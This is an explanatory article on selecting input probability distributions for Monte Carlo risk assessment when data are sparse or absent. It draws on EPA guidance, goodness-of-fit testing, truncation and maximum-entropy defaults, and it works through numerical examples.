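# Choosing input probability distributions when data are sparse or absent

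## What an input distribution is, and which EPA documents advise on choosing one

A risk model is a formula, or a chain of formulas, for estimating how likely a harm is or how large it will be. Its inputs are the quantities that go into the formula, and analysts rarely know all of them exactly. In a probabilistic risk model, the analyst gives each uncertain input a probability distribution, called an input distribution, which describes the values the input might take and how probable each range of values is.

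Choosing an input distribution is ordinary statistics when thousands of good measurements exist. With few or no measurements, the choice depends much more on judgement, and specialists disagree about how to make it. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has published a good deal of advice on this because its staff must estimate the doses of pollutants that people receive from water, soil, food and air, and they rarely have complete data on those people.

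### How a Monte Carlo model uses its inputs

Suppose that a town's drinking water contains a contaminant. A simple exposure equation gives the daily dose per kilogram of body weight:

dose = C × I / W

Here C is the concentration in the water (micrograms per litre), I is the amount a person drinks (litres per day) and W is the person's weight (kilograms). Someone who weighs 70 kg and drinks 2 litres a day of water containing 10 micrograms per litre takes in 10 × 2 / 70, or about 0.29 micrograms per kilogram per day.

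That figure is a point estimate, calculated from one value for each input. EPA's traditional assessments work this way, usually with cautious values for some inputs and typical values for others. EPA acknowledged in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment Methods and Case Studies* (2014) that the result then falls at an unknown point in the range of possible risks. Here, 0.29 could be the dose of an average resident or of one resident in a hundred.

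Monte Carlo analysis, a computer method that dates from the 1940s, replaces the single numbers with distributions. *Sensitivity Analysis* (2001), an appendix to EPA's guidance for Superfund (the federal programme for cleaning up contaminated sites), defines the method as repeated sampling from probability distributions to derive a distribution of outcomes. The computer draws one value each of C, I and W, calculates the dose, stores it and starts again. A first draw of 8, 1.5 and 60 gives a dose of 0.20, a second of 12, 2.5 and 75 gives 0.40, and a third of 10, 1.2 and 80 gives 0.15. After several thousand rounds, the stored doses form a distribution from which the analyst can read what share of doses exceeds a safety limit.

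In *Guiding Principles for Monte Carlo Analysis* (1997), EPA tells assessors always to run more rounds than they think necessary, because the average of the output often settles before its extremes do. Extra rounds reduce only the noise from random sampling, so they won't correct the error if the distribution for I is wrong.

Inputs may also be correlated. If heavier people tend to drink more, a model that draws I and W independently will pair light people with large intakes too often and so overstate the highest doses. EPA therefore expects an assessor to discuss and account for moderate or strong correlations between inputs. If a preliminary test shows that an input hardly affects the result, EPA accepts a point estimate instead of a distribution.

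### The vocabulary of distributions

For a quantity X that can take any value in a range, the probability density f describes how concentrated probability is around each value. The probability that X lies between a and b is the area under the curve from a to b, which is the integral of f over that interval. The height of f at a single point is not itself a probability.

The cumulative distribution function F adds up the density f from the left, so F(x) is the probability that X is less than or equal to x. The 95th percentile is the value x at which F(x) = 0.95, and the median is the 50th percentile. The mean is the probability-weighted average of all values, the integral of x·f(x). The mean and median are equal in a symmetric distribution but differ in a skewed one, because a few very large values raise the mean without moving the median. Superfund decisions depend on high percentiles, and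 EPA takes the 90th to the 99.9th percentile of risk as the range of "reasonable maximum exposure". Assessors usually have the least information about this part of a distribution.

A parametric distribution is defined by a formula with a few adjustable constants, called parameters. The normal distribution (the symmetric bell curve) has two parameters, the mean and the standard deviation, which measures spread. A lognormal variable, whose logarithm is normally distributed, takes only positive values, and its distribution has a long right tail. Parametric distributions can summarize large data sets with a few numbers. For example, EPA cites a data set of 5,600 tap-water intakes among children aged 1 to 11 that a lognormal distribution fits well with two parameters.

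An empirical distribution function (EDF) gives every observation in the data equal probability. Suppose that five residents drink 0.8, 1.1, 1.4, 2.0 and 3.2 litres a day. The EDF rises in steps of 0.2 at those values, with a median of 1.4 litres and a mean of 1.7. A Monte Carlo run using this EDF will never produce an intake above 3.2 litres, whereas a lognormal distribution fitted to the mean and standard deviation of the data's logarithms puts about 8 percent of residents above that level. Five observations are too few to show which is closer to the truth, and EPA found no consensus among researchers that either approach is generally better.

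The abbreviation "PDF" causes confusion because it stands for a parametric distribution function in EPA's *Report of the Workshop on Selecting Input Distributions For Probabilistic Assessments* (1999) and a probability density function in the Superfund guidance.

### Variability and uncertainty

Variability is real difference between people, places or times, while uncertainty is lack of knowledge. Further study can reduce uncertainty but not variability. Weighing more people, for example, gives a better estimate of how much body weight varies, but does not reduce the variation.

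A single input can involve both variability and uncertainty, as in EPA's example of body weight. An assessor may choose a normal distribution to represent how weight varies across a population. The mean of that distribution is a fixed number, but the assessor may not know it, and can represent this uncertainty with a uniform distribution, which treats every value between two limits as equally likely.

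Suppose, for illustration, that weight has a standard deviation of 15 kg and an unknown mean between 70 and 80 kg, while the water concentration is fixed at 10 micrograms per litre and the intake at 2 litres. The calculation now needs an outer loop that draws a possible mean and an inner loop that draws many people from the normal distribution with that mean. Each pass of the outer loop yields a complete distribution of doses. The 95th percentile of dose is about 0.44 micrograms per kilogram per day if the true mean is 70 kg, and about 0.36 if it is 80 kg, so the analyst can report that it lies between those values. A larger survey of weights would narrow that interval, but light people would still receive higher doses than heavy ones.

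EPA calls this a two-dimensional Monte Carlo analysis. In its worked example, the largest source of uncertainty in the risk estimate is the average concentration of a contaminant in soil. Increasing the number of soil samples from 25 to 50 brought the 90 percent confidence limits for the 95th-percentile risk below one in 100,000, assuming the new samples were consistent with the old ones.

Suppose instead that the analyst mixes the two kinds of distribution in a single loop and finds a 5 percent probability of exceeding the safety limit. This could mean that 5 percent of residents certainly exceed it, or that there is a 5 percent chance that every resident does. Those are very different situations for whoever has to decide what to do, and the single output distribution does not show which one applies.

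Probability also means different things for variability and uncertainty. For variability, EPA interprets a distribution as a relative frequency, such as the share of people who weigh less than 60 kg. For uncertainty, it interprets a distribution as a degree of belief. Some inputs, such as the average soil concentration at one site, have a single true value, so any distribution assigned to them expresses only a degree of belief. Most of the difficulty in choosing distributions without data arises with these inputs.

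### Sparse data, surrogate data and no data

Data are sparse when an analyst has some measurements of the right population but too few. There is no agreed minimum sample size, and EPA declines to offer a rule of thumb. A small sample gives a fair estimate of the mean or median but a poor one of the 95th percentile, and it is unlikely to contain the smallest and largest plausible values.

Surrogate data come from a population or setting other than the one under assessment, such as a national food survey applied to one region. Even a very large sample of such data can be misleading. Sometimes the direction of the error is clear. EPA's example is arsenic measurements taken near smelters, which would almost certainly overstate average exposure in the United States but could still support an estimate for the most exposed people. In other cases, such as when one state's data are used in a national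 assessment, the assessor may not know the direction. EPA considers surrogates reasonable for quantities like height, body weight and showering time, and advises collecting even a few local measurements as a check. H. Christopher Frey, who chaired the 1998 workshop, recorded the experts' view that extrapolating from a surrogate population always introduces uncertainty.

An analyst has no data when nobody has measured the quantity or anything close enough to stand in for it. The analyst may still know the quantity's limits or the likely shape of its distribution. For example, the fraction of a chemical that the body absorbs must be between 0 and 1, and the product of many random factors tends towards a lognormal distribution. Beyond facts like these, the analyst has to rely on judgement. Separating surrogate data from no data also takes judgement, because an analyst who looks hard enough can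 nearly always find measurements of some loosely similar quantity.

### The EPA documents and their standing

EPA's advice on these problems grew out of a May 1996 workshop where specialists from inside and outside the agency discussed how to prepare and review a Monte Carlo analysis. EPA published the results as the *Summary Report for the Workshop on Monte Carlo Analysis* (1996). A technical panel of EPA staff then drew on the workshop's recommendations to write the Guiding Principles of March 1997. EPA presents the sixteen principles as a minimum set, open to revision, and not as detailed technical guidance.

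On May 15, 1997, EPA's Deputy Administrator signed the *Policy for Use of Probabilistic Analysis in Risk Assessment* (1997), and EPA attached the Guiding Principles to it. The covering memorandum, *Use of Probabilistic Techniques (Including Monte Carlo Analysis) in Risk Assessment* (1997), went to the agency's assistant and regional administrators, General Counsel and Inspector General, with the endorsement of EPA's Science Policy Council. The policy carries the most institutional weight of all the documents. It states EPA's position that Monte Carlo analysis can be a viable tool "given adequate supporting data and credible assumptions", and it sets eight conditions for an acceptable assessment. Among other things, assessors must explain and justify their choice of distributions, discuss how representative their data are, and separate variability from uncertainty where possible.

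The attached principles permit distributions based on expert judgement, provided that the analyst is explicit about using it. EPA therefore cannot have meant "adequate supporting data" so strictly as to exclude distributions for quantities that nobody has measured.

The policy also committed EPA to hold further workshops. In the summer of 1997 a new panel began work on a framework for selecting input distributions, and a contractor tested it on drinking-water intake, inhalation rate and length of residence. The test showed that it was hard to tell whether data are representative and when to prefer an EDF to a parametric distribution. EPA brought both problems to 21 participants at a workshop in New York on April 21 and 22, 1998. EPA published the workshop report in January 1999 and states in it that the report "does not represent Agency guidance" and that the statements are the participants'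 individual views. The report is therefore good evidence of what a group of experienced practitioners thought, but not of what EPA requires.

EPA published its most detailed official advice in December 2001, in Volume III, Part A of the Risk Assessment Guidance for Superfund (RAGS), *Process for Conducting Probabilistic Risk Assessment*. Appendix B is entirely about selecting and fitting distributions. EPA notes there that many of the same principles appear in the 1998 workshop's report, so some of what the participants offered as individual opinion did enter guidance. The guidance is not binding. EPA explains in the main text that cleanup decisions rest on the statute and regulations, that its officials may depart from the guidance case by case, and that the agency may change it.

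The 2014 white paper on methods and case studies comes from EPA's Risk Assessment Forum, which also organised the workshops. It contains sixteen examples of probabilistic analysis in EPA's work, including several that used expert judgement. EPA says that it does not prescribe a specific approach.

EPA still listed these documents in 2026, except the 1996 summary, which is in its web archive. It updated its page for the *Report of the Workshop on Selecting Input Distributions for Probabilistic Assessments* on January 20, 2026, and that page links to the Guiding Principles. On the *Guiding Principles for Monte Carlo Analysis* page, EPA describes the principles as preliminary guidance. The Superfund volume was on EPA's list of guidance in March and still had its own page in June, under *Risk Assessment Guidance for Superfund (RAGS) Volume III*. The policy was online in May, on a page that also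 links to the white paper. A listing shows only that EPA has not withdrawn the document. The fullest advice on choosing a distribution is 25 years old, and EPA wrote it for contaminated sites.

In and around this body of work there are three main ways to describe an input when data are sparse or absent:

1. Use a default shape that depends on the few facts available, such as a minimum and a maximum, as EPA does in a table of preliminary distributions in Appendix B.
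2. Ask specialists for the distribution through a structured procedure, and record that it represents their opinion.
3. State only the bounds within which the distribution must lie, and carry those bounds through to the result.

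## Goodness-of-fit tests, truncation and the effect of shape when samples are small

An analyst who fits a parametric distribution to a few measurements has to decide whether the fit is adequate. Most statistical software offers goodness-of-fit tests for this. The analyst measures the distance between the data and the proposed distribution, then calculates the p-value, which is the probability of a distance at least that large if the data came from that distribution. By convention, the analyst rejects the distribution if the p-value is below 0.05, or equivalently if the distance exceeds a critical value.

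A goodness-of-fit test can provide evidence against a distribution, but failing to reject a distribution does not prove that the population follows it. EPA makes this point in its Superfund guidance, *RAGS Volume 3 Part A: Process for Conducting Probabilistic Risk Assessment* (2001). With small samples, this limitation matters more than the choice of test.

### How the three common tests work

The chi-square test uses counts. The analyst divides the range of values into k intervals, called bins, counts the observations in each (O) and calculates from the fitted curve how many to expect there (E). The test statistic adds up the discrepancies:

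χ² = Σ (O − E)² / E

Suppose that there are 100 measurements and ten bins that are equally probable under the fitted curve, so that E is 10 in each. If the counts are 14, 8, 9, 11, 7, 12, 10, 6, 9 and 14, the squared differences add up to 68 and χ² is 6.8. The analyst compares this with a chi-square distribution that has k − r − 1 degrees of freedom, where r is the number of parameters estimated from the data. A normal or lognormal curve has two parameters, which leaves 7 degrees of freedom and a critical value of 14.1 at the 5 percent level. The analyst therefore does not reject the curve. (The text of RAGS gives k in this formula as the number of sample values, which is a slip for the number of bins.)

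The result of a chi-square test can depend on how the analyst draws the bins. A common rule, which EPA repeats, is that each bin should have an expected count of at least five. A two-parameter distribution needs at least four bins to leave one degree of freedom, so under this rule the test needs at least 20 observations.

The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test needs no bins. It compares the empirical distribution function of the data, Fₙ, with the fitted cumulative distribution F, and takes the largest vertical gap between them:

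D = max |Fₙ(x) − F(x)|

The empirical distribution function Fₙ jumps at every observation, so the analyst checks the gap between it and the fitted distribution just before and just after each jump. EPA warns in RAGS that this test, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, is most sensitive near the median and so is of little use to regulators, who care mostly about the tails.

The Anderson-Darling test squares the gaps and gives more weight to those in the tails:

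A² = n ∫ (Fₙ − F)² / [F(1 − F)] dF

The denominator becomes small as F approaches 0 or 1, so a mismatch at the 99th percentile counts for far more than a mismatch of the same size at the median. EPA considers the test particularly useful for this reason.

The standard critical values for D and A² apply only if the analyst fixed the curve before seeing the data. In practice the analyst usually estimates the mean and standard deviation from the same data, which narrows the gaps between the curve and the data, so the critical values must be smaller too. For nine observations at the 5 percent level, the critical D is about 0.43 for a curve fixed in advance but only about 0.27 for a normal curve with an estimated mean and standard deviation. The critical A² falls from about 2.5 to about 0.75. An analyst who uses the larger values will accept curves that the test should reject.

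Subtracting r in the chi-square test makes the same kind of correction. For many other combinations of test and distribution, nobody has tabulated the right critical values, and EPA notes that analysts often use the standard values anyway, as a rough guide.

### Nine observations that fit almost anything

Nine invented measurements of a contaminant in water are 2, 3, 5, 6, 8, 11, 14, 19 and 27 micrograms per litre. Their mean is 10.6 and their standard deviation is 8.2. Their natural logarithms have a mean of 2.061 and a standard deviation of 0.853.

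For the fitted normal curve, the largest gap occurs at 8. Five of the nine observations, or 55.6 percent, are at or below that value, while the curve puts only 37.8 percent of its probability there. D is therefore 0.18. For the lognormal curve D is 0.10, and both figures are well below 0.27. The Anderson-Darling statistics, adjusted for sample size, are 0.41 for the normal and 0.13 for the lognormal, against a critical value of 0.75. The analyst can't reject either curve, yet they disagree about high concentrations:

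- Normal 99th percentile: 10.6 + 2.326 × 8.2 ≈ 30 micrograms per litre
- Lognormal 99th percentile: exp(2.061 + 2.326 × 0.853) ≈ 57 micrograms per litre

The normal curve also assigns a 10 percent probability to negative concentrations, which are impossible. An analyst can reject the curve for that reason without any test. Goodness-of-fit tests do not detect this problem because they compare the curve only with the observations.

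The test would not reject even a uniform distribution. If someone had proposed before sampling that every concentration between 0 and 30 was equally likely, D would be 0.31, which is below the critical value of 0.43 for a distribution fixed in advance.

Very large samples create the opposite problem. The critical D for a fitted normal curve shrinks roughly as 0.89/√n, so the analyst rejects a curve that is off anywhere by more than 27 percentage points with nine observations, but by more than 0.9 of a point with 10,000. The chi-square test behaves in the same way. Suppose the fitted curve puts 10 percent of the distribution in each of ten bins, but the true shares are 9.5 or 10.5 percent. This misfit adds about 0.0025n to χ² on average. With 100 observations it adds 0.25, which is too little to notice in a statistic that averages about 7 by chance. With 10,000 it adds 25, and the analyst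 will nearly always reject the curve even though it is good enough for almost any risk estimate.

Haas (1997), in *Importance of Distributional Form in Characterizing Inputs to Monte Carlo Risk Assessments*, examined the lognormal, Weibull, gamma and inverse Gaussian distributions, all of which can describe positive, right-skewed quantities. He concluded that it takes more than 200 observations to distinguish them reliably. But in 1998 Emran Dawoud, a risk assessor at Oak Ridge National Laboratory who attended the EPA workshop as an observer, remarked that assessors were fitting lognormal distributions to only a few samples.

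### Why the workshop preferred plots

The experts at the workshop agreed unanimously that the most important check on a fit is to look at the data and the fitted curve together. They particularly liked probability plots, on which a perfect fit is a straight line. To make one for the normal distribution, the analyst sorts the n observations and assigns the i-th smallest the percentile 100(i − 0.5)/n. The analyst then converts each percentile to a z-score, the number of standard deviations from the mean at which a normal distribution reaches that percentile, and plots the observations against these scores. The slope of the line through the points estimates the standard deviation, and its height at z = 0 estimates the mean. For a lognormal distribution, the analyst first takes the logarithms of the observations.

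In the nine-value example, the fitted normal line predicts −2.6 for the smallest observation, 10.6 for the middle one and 23.7 for the largest. The observed values are 2, 8 and 27, so the points bend above the line at both ends, as right-skewed data typically do. The lognormal line predicts 2.0, 7.9 and 30.6. Nine points can bend like that by chance, so the plot can't establish which distribution is right. Unlike a p-value, though, it shows the analyst where each one fits poorly.

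A few odd values at the low end can cause a test to reject a curve that fits well at the high end, which is usually the part that matters for the decision. According to EPA, the workshop group was comfortable overriding a test in such a case if the assessor explains why the curve failed. Plots can also reveal structure that nobody was testing for. In an example in RAGS, surveyors estimated 52 meal sizes by measuring the fish that anglers had caught and asking how many people would eat them. The meal sizes fail two normality tests. Their probability plot has a kink at about 400 grams, which suggests that the sample mixes two groups, one eating much larger portions than the other.

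Some workshop participants objected to judging fit by eye. Lawrence Myers, a statistician at the Research Triangle Institute, said that in a courtroom he would rather defend a distribution with a quantitative model than with a graph. He thought the problem with goodness-of-fit tests was their hypothesis that the true distribution belongs exactly to the proposed family, and suggested testing whether it is sufficiently close. One expert feared that practitioners would look for a test that gave the answer they wanted. Myers's proposal would keep tests on large samples from rejecting a distribution over small departures, but tests on small samples would still accept almost any distribution. One of the specialists whom EPA had consulted for a background paper also pointed out that people's judgements differ, so anyone comparing thousands of Superfund sites needs a common method.

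EPA's eventual guidance in RAGS sets no cutoff for the p-value. It asks assessors to report the p-value and say whether the fit is good or poor, and it gives tests less weight than plots and knowledge of the mechanism that produces the data. It advises using tests to reject poor fits, because several distributions will often pass and ranking them means little.

One workshop participant worried instead that a strict requirement to pass a test might discourage people from collecting data, because a curve is harder to reject when there are few observations. This incentive exists when the party doing the assessment has a stake in the result. Companies that may have to pay for a Superfund cleanup sometimes commission probabilistic assessments, and EPA staff at the workshop expected to review one for PCBs, a class of toxic industrial chemicals, in the Hudson River. If the rule were that the lognormal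 must not fail at the 5 percent level, a company with nine samples would be more likely to pass than one with 900. A requirement to show how uncertain the fitted percentiles are would favor the company with more samples.

### Putting a band around the fitted curve

The bootstrap can show that uncertainty. In the parametric version, the computer draws a sample of the same size as the real one from the fitted curve, fits a new curve to it, and repeats this many times. The spread of the new curves indicates how much the original fit could have differed because of chance in sampling.

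Frey, the workshop's chair, demonstrated this with nine measured PCB concentrations. According to EPA, he fitted a lognormal distribution and generated 2,000 artificial samples of nine values. The resulting band was wide, and widest at the tails. When he repeated this with a normal distribution, the band was narrower in the upper tail, but the lower tail included negative concentrations. The normal fit's apparent precision therefore came from the assumed shape, not the measurements.

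The invented concentrations behave in the same way. A rough calculation suggests that a bootstrap would give the 99th percentile a 90 percent interval of about 20 to 140 micrograms per litre under the lognormal curve and about 20 to 40 under the normal curve.

Frey noted that such ranges will typically overlap for rival shapes, so differences between their upper percentiles may not be statistically significant. In that case the sample can't show which shape is right, but the choice may still matter because the model's user has to adopt one upper tail or another. A band drawn around one assumed shape also doesn't account for the possibility that the shape itself is wrong.

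### Truncation

Normal and lognormal distributions have no upper limit, so a long simulation will occasionally draw a value that nobody would believe. Truncation prevents this by imposing a minimum a, a maximum b, or both. The remaining density must still integrate to 1, so the analyst divides it by the probability that is left:

g(x) = f(x) / [F(b) − F(a)] for a ≤ x ≤ b, and g(x) = 0 elsewhere

Cutting off only the top of a distribution always lowers its mean, because the probability that belonged to the largest values now goes to smaller ones. For a lognormal distribution with a maximum b and no minimum, the new mean is

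m × Φ[(ln b − μ − σ²)/σ] / Φ[(ln b − μ)/σ]

Here m is the original mean, μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the logarithms, and Φ is the cumulative distribution of a standard normal variable. The lognormal curve that fits the nine concentrations has a mean of 11.3. The effect of truncating it depends heavily on where the cut falls:

| Maximum (micrograms per litre) | Probability removed | Mean | 99th percentile |
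|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 11.3 | 57 |
| 100 | 0.14% | 11.1 | 55 |
| 30 | 5.8% | 9.2 | 28 |

Truncating the lognormal distribution at 30 lowers its mean by almost a fifth and halves its 99th percentile, which ends up below that of the normal curve. A maximum of 30 might look reasonable to someone whose largest observation is 27, but it removes the long tail that was the reason for choosing a lognormal distribution.

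Frey writes in the EPA report's workshop summary that most of the experts seemed to regard truncation as a "last resort". One asked whether truncating a lognormal invalidates the case for using it. The group suggested trying a shape with a lighter tail instead. Some thought truncation usually unnecessary, because extreme values seldom come up in a few thousand draws, and one expert dismissed the subject as nitpicking. That criticism is fair for the cut at 100, which would affect about 7 draws in 5,000, but the cut at 30 would affect about 290.

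The fuller record of the discussion shows more support for truncation than the summary does. One participant said truncating a distribution at two or three standard deviations was not uncommon, because assessors do not want to generate 1,500-pound people. Another saw a clear role for truncation where there is a strong scientific or engineering reason for the limit.

Section B.5.7 of RAGS treats truncation as an ordinary step in fitting an unbounded distribution. EPA's example limits adult body weight to between 30 and 180 kg, although EPA acknowledges that some adults fall outside that range. EPA calls the choice subjective, urges caution and wants local stakeholders to take part. It tells assessors to pay most attention to the maximum for inputs in the numerator of the risk equation, and to the minimum for inputs in the denominator, such as body weight.

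EPA also acknowledges that truncation changes a distribution's parameters. In its example, truncating a normal distribution at 300 lowers the mean from 100 to 85. Those figures imply a standard deviation of about 125, which would put a fifth of the original distribution below zero. If the input can't be negative, the normal was a poor choice even before truncation, which supports the workshop's suspicion that needing to truncate a distribution is often a sign that its shape is wrong.

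A physical limit, such as the solubility of a chemical in water, is a good reason to truncate. Someone's estimate of a plausible maximum is a much weaker one. A workshop participant described assessors who had relied on a facility's operators to predict contaminant releases and had missed surges that later turned out to make up 20 to 30 percent of the distribution. A maximum based on the same operators' judgement would have excluded those surges. An analyst who truncates should refit the curve with the limit in place and report the mean before and after.

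### Whether the undecided shape changes the answer

If a small sample can't identify the shape of a distribution, the analyst needs to know how much harm a wrong choice does. Several studies found that it does little. In RAGS, EPA cites simulation experiments from 1992 and 1994 in which the shape of the inputs had a minimal effect on the upper percentiles of risk, as long as their means and variances stayed the same. Haan, Storm and colleagues tested the hydrologic model AGNPS and concluded that good estimates of the means and variances of its inputs matter more than the form of their distributions.

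There is a mathematical reason to expect this. If a model's output Y changes roughly in proportion to small changes in its independent inputs X₁, X₂ and so on, then

Var(Y) ≈ Σ (∂Y/∂Xᵢ)² Var(Xᵢ)

The formula uses the variance of each input but not the shape of its distribution. A high output also doesn't require any single input to be extreme. For example, a fairly light person who drinks a fairly large amount of fairly contaminated water receives a high dose, even though none of the three values is in the far tail of its distribution. For similar reasons, several workshop experts argued that an assessor can learn enough about the tail of the output without knowing the tails of all the inputs.

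The amount of soil that young children swallow is a case where shape mattered a great deal. At the workshop, one expert described fitting several parametric and non-parametric distributions to soil-ingestion data. According to EPA, the choice changed the cleanup goals (the concentrations to which a site must be cleaned) by a factor of two to three, with possible consequences for cost. A worked example in RAGS shows how such a difference can arise. EPA fitted a lognormal distribution and a beta distribution, which has a fixed minimum and maximum, to published percentiles of daily soil ingestion:

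| Percentile | Reported (mg/day) | Beta | Lognormal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25th | 10 | 13 | 11 |
| 50th | 45 | 44 | 31 |
| 75th | 88 | 100 | 86 |
| 95th | 208 | 205 | 375 |
| 99th | 225 | 322 | 3,346 |

The lognormal fits better than the beta at the 25th and 75th percentiles, but at the 99th it is about 15 times too high, and EPA concluded that the comparison favours the beta. EPA had only the percentiles, not the original measurements, so the standard goodness-of-fit tests did not apply. Software will still produce p-values from percentiles alone, but it treats the number of reported percentiles as the sample size.

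This result is compatible with the reassuring studies, because the two fitted curves have very different variances. The lognormal has a standard deviation of 292 mg a day, while the parameters of the beta distribution imply one of about 66 mg a day. Haas found that the upper tails of his four distributions differ less when the relative standard deviation (the standard deviation divided by the mean) is below 1, and this ratio is about 3 for the lognormal fit to the soil data.

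The nine concentrations allow a cleaner comparison, because gamma and lognormal distributions are both skewed to the right and never negative. The middle column below gives the figures from maximum likelihood, which chooses the parameters that make the observed data most probable. The last column gives the 99th percentile when each distribution has the sample's mean and standard deviation.

| Shape | 99th percentile, fitted by maximum likelihood | 99th percentile, mean 10.6 and standard deviation 8.2 |
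|---|---|---|
| Normal | 29 | 30 |
| Gamma | 36 | 38 |
| Lognormal | 51 | 41 |

The observations are almost equally probable under the best gamma and lognormal curves (the ratio is 1.01), so they give no reason to prefer either, but the 99th percentiles differ by 15 micrograms per litre. The difference shrinks to 3 when the two curves have the same mean and standard deviation, so most of it comes from the spread that each fit implies, which is 7.8 for the gamma and 10.4 for the lognormal. Small technical choices also matter. The earlier lognormal figure was 57 rather than 51 only because the usual formula for a sample standard deviation divides by eight, whereas maximum likelihood divides by nine.

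The finding that shape hardly matters therefore depends on knowing the mean and variance, but an analyst with nine observations does not know the variance. Even if the population were normal, a sample standard deviation of 8.2 from nine values would give a 95 percent confidence interval of 5.6 to 15.8 for the true standard deviation. The uncertainty would generally be greater for a skewed population.

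### Separate runs for rival shapes

In RAGS, EPA advises analysts left with several candidate shapes to run a separate simulation with each, and generally not to give the candidates ad hoc probabilities and mix them in one simulation. With the nine concentrations, for example, taking half the draws from the gamma curve and half from the lognormal, both fitted by maximum likelihood, gives a 99th percentile between 43 and 44 micrograms per litre. By changing the weights, the analyst can get any answer between 36 and 51, and a reader who sees only the final distribution can't tell how much the weights affected it.

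Suppose a regulator requires the 99th percentile to be below 40. Separate runs give 36 and 51, so whether the water passes depends on the choice of shape, which the data can't determine, and it may be worth paying for more samples. The mixed run shows only that the water fails. If the limit were 60, the water would pass under both curves and nobody would need to choose between them.

A Bayesian analyst can avoid ad hoc weights by giving each shape a prior probability and updating it according to how well that shape predicts the data. This is sound when the data discriminate between the candidates. If the likelihood ratio is close to 1, the updated weights will be nearly the same as the prior weights and again open to the objection that they are ad hoc.

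Five inputs with three possible shapes each would need 243 separate runs to cover every combination, so the analyst has to limit the exercise to the inputs that matter most. The runs also cover only the shapes that someone thought to include, and a list of single curves would have missed the two groups of anglers. One of the specialists consulted before the workshop recommended trying the two, three or four best-fitting distributions to see whether the decision changes. Another, quoted in the same EPA paper, preferred to keep every distribution that the data could not rule out and calculate bounds on the result.

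## Maximum-entropy defaults

An analyst who has no measurements cannot fit a curve, but may still know something about the quantity, such as its limits or average. Many distributions will be consistent with those facts. The maximum-entropy rule is to choose the one with the greatest entropy, a measure of how widely the probability is spread. EPA relies partly on this rule for the default distribution shapes in its Superfund guidance.

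### Jaynes's argument

The rule generalises an idea that Ferson, Ginzburg and Akçakaya, in *Whereof one cannot speak*, trace to Pierre-Simon Laplace. Laplace argued that someone who knows only a quantity's minimum and maximum should treat all the values in between as equally likely, because any other distribution would express information about their relative likelihood that the person does not have.

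In 1957 the physicist Edwin Jaynes extended this reasoning to cases where the analyst knows more than the limits. According to *Jaynes and the Principle of Maximum Entropy*, he showed that thermodynamic entropy and the entropy Claude Shannon had defined for information theory follow from the same logic, so statistical mechanics can be understood as a kind of statistical inference. The argument applies beyond physics to any uncertain quantity. Jaynes held that a distribution should agree with everything the analyst knows and be as noncommittal as possible about everything else. An analyst who chooses a less spread-out distribution is asserting something they do not know.

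For a list of possible outcomes with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, Shannon's entropy is

H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

Entropy is 0 when one outcome is certain, 0.33 when two outcomes have probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and 0.69 when each has a probability of 0.5, the maximum for two outcomes.

Other formulas also measure spread, but in his later book, *Probability Theory: The Logic of Science* (2003), Jaynes supports entropy with a counting argument that he credits to Graham Wallis. If someone hands out 12 equal units of probability at random among three outcomes, there are 34,650 ways to give each outcome four units, but only 132 ways to give the first outcome ten and the others one each. When the number of units N is large, the number of ways to produce an allocation with entropy H grows roughly as exp(N × H). So among the allocations that fit the known facts, the one with the greatest entropy can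 arise in far more ways than any that differs from it noticeably.

### Deriving the distributions

For a quantity that can take any value in a range, the sum becomes an integral over the probability density f:

h = −∫ f(x) ln f(x) dx

Suppose that the analyst knows the averages of certain functions of the quantity. Call the functions gₖ(x) and their averages cₖ. Knowing the mean, for example, amounts to knowing the average of g(x) = x. The analyst wants the f that makes h as large as possible while satisfying

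∫ f dx = 1 and ∫ gₖ f dx = cₖ for every k

The standard method is to attach a multiplier λ to each constraint and find the f at which the following expression stops changing when f changes slightly at any point:

−∫ f ln f dx − (λ₀ − 1)(∫ f dx − 1) − Σ λₖ(∫ gₖ f dx − cₖ)

Differentiating with respect to f(x) and setting the result to zero gives

−ln f(x) − λ₀ − Σ λₖ gₖ(x) = 0

and therefore

f(x) = exp(−λ₀ − Σ λₖ gₖ(x)), or f(x) ∝ exp(−Σ λₖ gₖ(x))

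The analyst chooses λ₀ to make the total probability 1 and the other multipliers to give the required averages. The resulting density f has the greatest entropy of any density with those averages. If q is any density with the same averages, then ln f has the same average under q as under f, because ln f is a constant plus a weighted sum of the gₖ. Therefore h(f) − h(q) = ∫ q ln(q/f) dx, which is never negative and is zero only if q and f are the same distribution.

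Four cases cover most of what analysts use.

If the analyst knows only a minimum a and a maximum b, there are no functions gₖ, so f is constant. The result is the uniform distribution, f(x) = 1/(b − a), as Laplace argued.

If the quantity can't be negative and the analyst knows its mean m, then g(x) = x and f(x) ∝ exp(−λx). This is the exponential distribution, whose mean is 1/λ, so λ = 1/m.

If the quantity can take any real value and the analyst knows its mean m and standard deviation s, the functions are x and (x − m)². The exponent is then quadratic in x, and matching the mean and standard deviation gives the normal distribution, f(x) ∝ exp(−(x − m)²/(2s²)).

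If the analyst knows a minimum, a maximum and a mean, f(x) is again proportional to exp(−λx), but only between a and b. This is a truncated exponential distribution. There is no simple formula for λ, and the analyst has to solve this equation numerically:

m = a + 1/λ − (b − a)/(exp(λ(b − a)) − 1)

A mean below the midpoint gives a positive λ and a density that falls from left to right. A mean above the midpoint gives a negative λ and a rising density. A mean at the midpoint gives a λ of zero and a uniform distribution.

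### A quantity between 0 and 100 with a mean of 10

Suppose a factory stores a chemical in many identical containers and wants to know what percentage of its contents a container loses through leaks. The percentage must be between 0 and 100. Nobody has measured the losses from individual containers, but the factory's purchase and sales records show that the average loss is 10 percent.

The equation for λ becomes 10 = 1/λ − 100/(exp(100λ) − 1). Trying λ = 0.1 gives a mean of 9.995, which is slightly too low, and λ = 0.09995 gives 10. The probability of a loss above 50 percent is

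(exp(−50λ) − exp(−100λ)) / (1 − exp(−100λ)) ≈ 0.0067

or about 0.7 percent. The median loss is 6.9 percent and the 99th percentile is 46 percent.

Before the analyst used the mean, the best choice was a uniform distribution from 0 to 100, which has an entropy of ln 100, or 4.61. Knowing the mean reduces the entropy to 3.30. A uniform distribution from 0 to 20 also has a mean of 10, but its entropy is only 3.00. An analyst who chose it would be claiming, without support from the records, that no container loses more than a fifth of its contents.

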